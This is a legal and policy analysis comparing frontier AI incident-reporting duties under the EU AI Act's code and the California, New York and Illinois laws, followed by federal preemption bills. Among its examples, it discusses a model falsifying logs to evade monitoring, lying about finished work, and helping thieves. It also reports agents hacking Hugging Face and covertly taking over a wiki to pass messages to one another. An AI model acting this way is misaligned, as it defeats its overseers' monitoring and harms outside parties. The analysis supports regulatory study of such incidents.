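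Under the AI Act, an incident or malfunction counts as serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*; Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems does not deal with Article 55, so it doesn't settle how the definition applies to general-purpose models.

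| Rules | Event | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days |
| Chapter | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | 5 days |
| Chapter | Death | Same | 10 days |
| Chapter | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Same | 15 days |
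| California | Critical safety incident | Company discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York | Critical safety incident | Company determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred | 72 hours |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Company discovers the risk | 24 hours |

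A company might argue that the "or" in New York's law lets it wait for its own formal determination. Illinois avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test. California's deadline gives a company the most room for delay, since SB 53 doesn't specify when a company that is still investigating has "discovered" an incident.

The code also requires more detailed reports than the states do. The states ask for little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. A signatory's first report must also cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's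 *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

### A theft that leads to a death

Suppose that criminals steal the weights of a large frontier developer's model and use them in an attack that kills one person. The developer has signed the Chapter and offers the model in the EU and all three states. It learns all these facts at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. Its deadlines are as follows:

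- **Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.:** if the incident poses an imminent risk of further death or serious injury, tell the police or another suitable authority.
- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.:** report to New York's DIGIT, and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general.
- **Saturday 6 March:** send the AI Office an initial report on the theft.
- **Thursday 11 March:** report the death to the AI Office.
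- **Tuesday 16 March:** report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

In practice, the company would have to tell the AI Office about the death by 6 March, because its report on the theft must describe the resulting harm. The Chapter uses "business days" for some other deadlines, so "days" here presumably includes weekends. If the company files on 6 March and hasn't resolved the case, its next update is due by 3 April.

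### Three harder cases

None of the three states requires a developer to report that human thieves copied a model's weights if nobody is hurt, even if the thieves work for a hostile government. A report would be required only if the theft caused catastrophic property damage or if the model had deceived its developer to help the thieves.

It is unclear whether the EU rules require a company to report a theft of weights that causes no other harm. The Chapter lists theft of weights among the breaches that a signatory must report within five days. But its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and a theft doesn't by itself produce any of the Act's four outcomes. A company could argue that the five-day deadline only speeds up reports of thefts that also cause serious harm. The AI Office could reply that the Chapter expressly lists such thefts, or that losing control of such valuable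 weights is serious harm to property, even though the company still has its own copy. A signatory would be wise to report, but a company that hasn't signed has a stronger case for not reporting.

If a user dies after a model gives them harmful advice, the Chapter requires the company to report within ten days of becoming aware of the model's involvement, even if the model led to the death only indirectly. A reasonably likely suspicion of a causal link is enough. Signatories must also look for incidents in police reports, the media and social media. Causation is difficult to judge, especially if the user was already ill or had other sources of advice.

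The state laws probably don't require a report. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and bad advice in an ordinary conversation is not obviously a "loss of control". The statutes don't define that phrase, so a lawyer might argue that it covers a model that ignores its safety training, but that reading would also cover almost any harmful answer.

Suppose a model harms nobody but, during ordinary work, falsifies logs so that its developer's monitoring misses what it is doing. California and New York require a report if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment first. A model that lies about finishing a coding task would not have to be reported, because it hasn't subverted any controls or monitoring.

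The same event doesn't seem to be a serious incident under the AI Act, since nobody has suffered harm. It may be a "near miss", which the Chapter defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own. But if it materially undermines the company's reasons for thinking the model safe, the company must update its Model Report, so the AI Office may learn of it later.

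### The first real incidents

OpenAI's models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to KQED. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the hack. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. The models had cheated, but public evidence didn't show whether they had tried to hide it. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was limited. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also cites a Politico report that the hack fell outside California's rules.

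The two lawyers mainly object that the test requires a company to establish deception and increased danger before it has to report, even though reports are meant to help officials discover such things. They argue that states should require reports of model theft and loss of control even when there is no harm. This would mean more false alarms, but the added burden would be small while the reports remain so short.

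*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that Article 55's duties apply to models on the market, and OpenAI has said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. But Recital 115 of the Act refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but don't create duties.

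OpenAI has filed at least one incident report in Europe. Its agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. The Commission would not say when it received the report. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, which shows a limit of any system that relies on companies to notice their own incidents.

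In another case, known as RubyGems, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report, though the AI Office was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

There seem to be no official figures yet on how many reports companies have filed. California must produce anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The Chapter contains no similar commitment by the AI Office. In a November 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had internal procedures, and OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans for AI safety incidents. A low total in California's first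 report could therefore mean that few incidents occurred, that companies missed or failed to report them, or that most fell outside the law's definition.

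## Whether the rules are converging, and whether Europe is the cause

People often claim that these rules are converging and that the EU is the cause, which would make the convergence an example of what legal scholars call the Brussels effect. But the rules could be converging without European influence, because American states can copy one another, and legislators on both continents can copy what companies already do.

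### How the state laws came to match

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she signed it on 19 December with significant changes that aligned it with California's law. The legislature passed those changes in 2026 as an amending bill, S8828.

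The amendment replaced New York's compute-based test for a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The firm describes the core transparency duties as "largely intact". That is broadly fair, since developers still have to write a safety document, publish it and report incidents. But the amendment took its main definitions and ten framework topics from California, and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The firm says the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are now identical.

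New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added its register of large developers. Illinois's SB 315 then combined whistleblower protection like California's with New York's deadline and a similar disclosure filing, and added the annual audit.

Hochul said New York's law created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the three laws as a single emerging framework. For the largest developers, it seems reasonable to call this a de facto national standard, because none is likely to give up its customers in all three states. The standard may not stay uniform, though, because each state's officials will interpret their own statute, and New York's new office can make rules that require additional reports or publications.

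The state laws resemble the Chapter more in form than in content, because only the Chapter requires a state-of-the-art framework, outside testing and a halt when risks are unacceptable. A company could fairly easily adapt a framework written for the AI Office to satisfy all three states, mainly by publishing it, but a framework written only for California could fall far short of the Chapter's requirements.

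### What a Brussels effect would involve

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). In its de facto form, companies that must follow EU rules in Europe choose to follow them everywhere, because running two systems would cost more. In its de jure form, other governments adopt EU-style rules. Bradford argues that the de facto form can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already follows EU rules worldwide has a reason to want its domestic competitors to face them too.

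Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate it, and the will to set strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as sales to European consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for Europe.

The first four conditions hold reasonably well for frontier AI, although a company can withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did with its multimodal Llama models in 2024. The last holds for only some of the Chapter's duties. Training a frontier model costs so much that a company is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If the Chapter leads a company to filter dangerous material out of its training data, American users get the filtered model too. Reports are much easier to separate. A company can send the AI Office a long Model Report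 with test samples and publish a few paragraphs in California.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They predicted that parts of the AI Act would produce both forms of the effect, and thought the de facto form especially likely for high-risk AI systems from large American technology companies. But they studied the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules specific to general-purpose models. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so nobody can yet test their main prediction. Their reasoning about the cost of making two versions of a product still applies to frontier models.

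### Whether companies apply the EU rules everywhere

OpenAI wrote one public document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet both SB 53 and the Chapter. This is weak evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, because a company facing two overlapping sets of rules would naturally write a single document, whichever rules came first.

Anthropic's case points more towards California as the cause. It signed the Code in the summer of 2025, but published its Frontier Compliance Framework only in December, days before SB 53 took effect. SB 53 requires publication, whereas the Chapter requires at most a public summary. Europeans can therefore read these frameworks in full partly because of a Californian law, so on publication California seems to have influenced Europe.

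Better evidence would be a company meeting the Chapter's stricter demands where no law requires it to. Anthropic instead loosened its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which applies worldwide, in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development. It had already signed the Code, which forbids it to proceed when risks are unacceptable. That duty still applies to models Anthropic sells in the EU, and because it sells the same models elsewhere, the Chapter could affect releases in other countries. There seems to be no public case yet of a company delaying or changing a worldwide release because of the Chapter.

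### Whether California copied the EU

The dates make it almost impossible that California copied directly from the final Code. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced on 9 July 2025 that he was expanding it to require published frameworks and reports. The Commission published the Code the next day. California could have borrowed from the drafts, which had been public since November 2024, but Wiener credited an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened.

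That group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) refers to the EU AI Act, but it bases much of its argument on case studies from the histories of the internet, tobacco and energy industries. SB 53's findings cite the expert group and don't mention the EU. They also state that major AI developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but some didn't report enough to protect the public. California therefore presented the law as making an existing industry practice compulsory and more consistent.

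The compute threshold also suggests an American origin. California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations" and set the line at 10^26. Both the phrase and the number appear in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. The EU AI Act counts only floating-point operations and uses 10^25. California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, would also have required developers to write a safety protocol. Wiener introduced it in February 2024, before the AI Act became law, and Newsom vetoed it that September.

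The companies themselves are the more likely common source. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within the next eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

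This history explains why the American and European rules have the same structure. It also helps explain one of their main differences. The Seoul commitments contained a stopping rule, and the Chapter made a version of it compulsory for signatories. The states required companies to publish frameworks and follow them, but let each company decide whether to include such a rule.

On the evidence so far, the de jure Brussels effect on the state laws looks weak, but European influence may still have mattered in less visible ways. A company that had agreed to write a framework for the AI Office could hardly tell California that writing one was impossible. Ideas also spread through people involved in both debates, such as Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the Chapter and had publicly supported SB 1047.

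### Whether one regime accepts compliance with another

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU Code or a similar framework, or had made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. California enacted SB 53 the following month without adopting the proposal.

Under OpenAI's wording, a company could have complied with California law just by signing the Code. It could have broken the Code without breaking California law, and Californians would have had to rely on the AI Office to notice. They would also have lost the right to read the company's framework. The proposal did address a real problem, since large developers have to describe the same safeguards several times for different authorities. A narrower version might have worked better. For instance, California could accept a copy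 of a company's EU incident report, which contains more than SB 53 requires and would usually arrive within California's 15-day deadline.

The states chose to recognise only federal rules. As Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains, a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own requirements. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version, and the state treats following it as compliance and breaking it as a violation of state law. This avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's proposal.

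California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, but Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. Morrison Foerster suggests the clauses may help the state laws survive a future federal statute by reducing the conflict a court would look for. None of the clauses covers the Code, and the AI Act gives companies no automatic credit for complying with an American state law.

### The White House and the companies

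On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt since then at preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. The group is right that the president can't do this alone, but its claim that no agency can is too broad, because an agency can sometimes preempt state law if Congress has given it that power.

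The administration has since turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks other systems in unintended ways;
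- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as formalising self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord calls for outside checks, which California and New York don't require, and it includes Meta, which refused to sign the Code. It creates no new legal requirements, but state law could give some of its promises legal force. A large frontier developer that copied those promises into its published framework would have to keep them.

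### Bills in Congress

Congress can override the state laws, but its attempts have failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) reported that Republicans were seeking support for another version of the ban that November.

The 2026 proposals are more serious because they would replace the state duties with federal ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. In July they reworked its main safety provisions and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act. The Future of Privacy Forum compares the June draft with the state laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July bill.

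| | State laws | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Largely the same as the states | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Outside checks | Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | Licensed verifier, every six months | Annual audit; also ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier for the very largest |
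| Maximum penalty | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Effect on state laws | None | Three-year ban on laws that specifically regulate model development | Ban on new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover some companies that the states regulate lightly. A developer with $400 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would have to write a framework under the federal bill, but not under any of the state laws.

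The bill would also bring American rules closer to Europe's in substance. The federal government would set minimum requirements for frameworks. A licensed verifier would judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. A substantial difference would remain, because the bill, unlike the Chapter, would not cover large-scale manipulation.

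It is not entirely clear how much state law the bill would remove. Its ban on "new" state obligations could leave existing laws in place, but the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. California's whistleblower protections might remain, because whistleblowing is not among the subjects the summary lists.

### Whether there should be one federal rule

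The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The three laws share most of their wording, so the patchwork in frontier safety is still small, and the argument depends mainly on what other states might do next.

Expertise is a better reason for federal rules. The federal government has secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that state officials usually can't see. The June draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, up from $15 million now (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). New York's office is still new and small.

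Opposition to preemption comes from both left and right. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, who called it a "non-starter". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another worry is that Congress might block the states and then leave its own law unchanged for years. Illinois could add audits less than a year after California acted because no federal law prevented it. Congress could instead set a minimum that states could exceed, but companies would then not get the single rule they want.

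The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of feedback, according to Capitol Releases. In the same release, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he saw flaws in it. Based on the July summary, the bill looks worthwhile on safety grounds because it would replace state rules that let each company choose its own standard with national minimum standards and a power to stop a dangerous model. It would look much worse if Congress kept the preemption and weakened the rest.

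As of December 2026, no federal law has replaced the state rules. The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text still to come. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith et al. (2026) expect that the election won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and closer ties with Europe. Any federal bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
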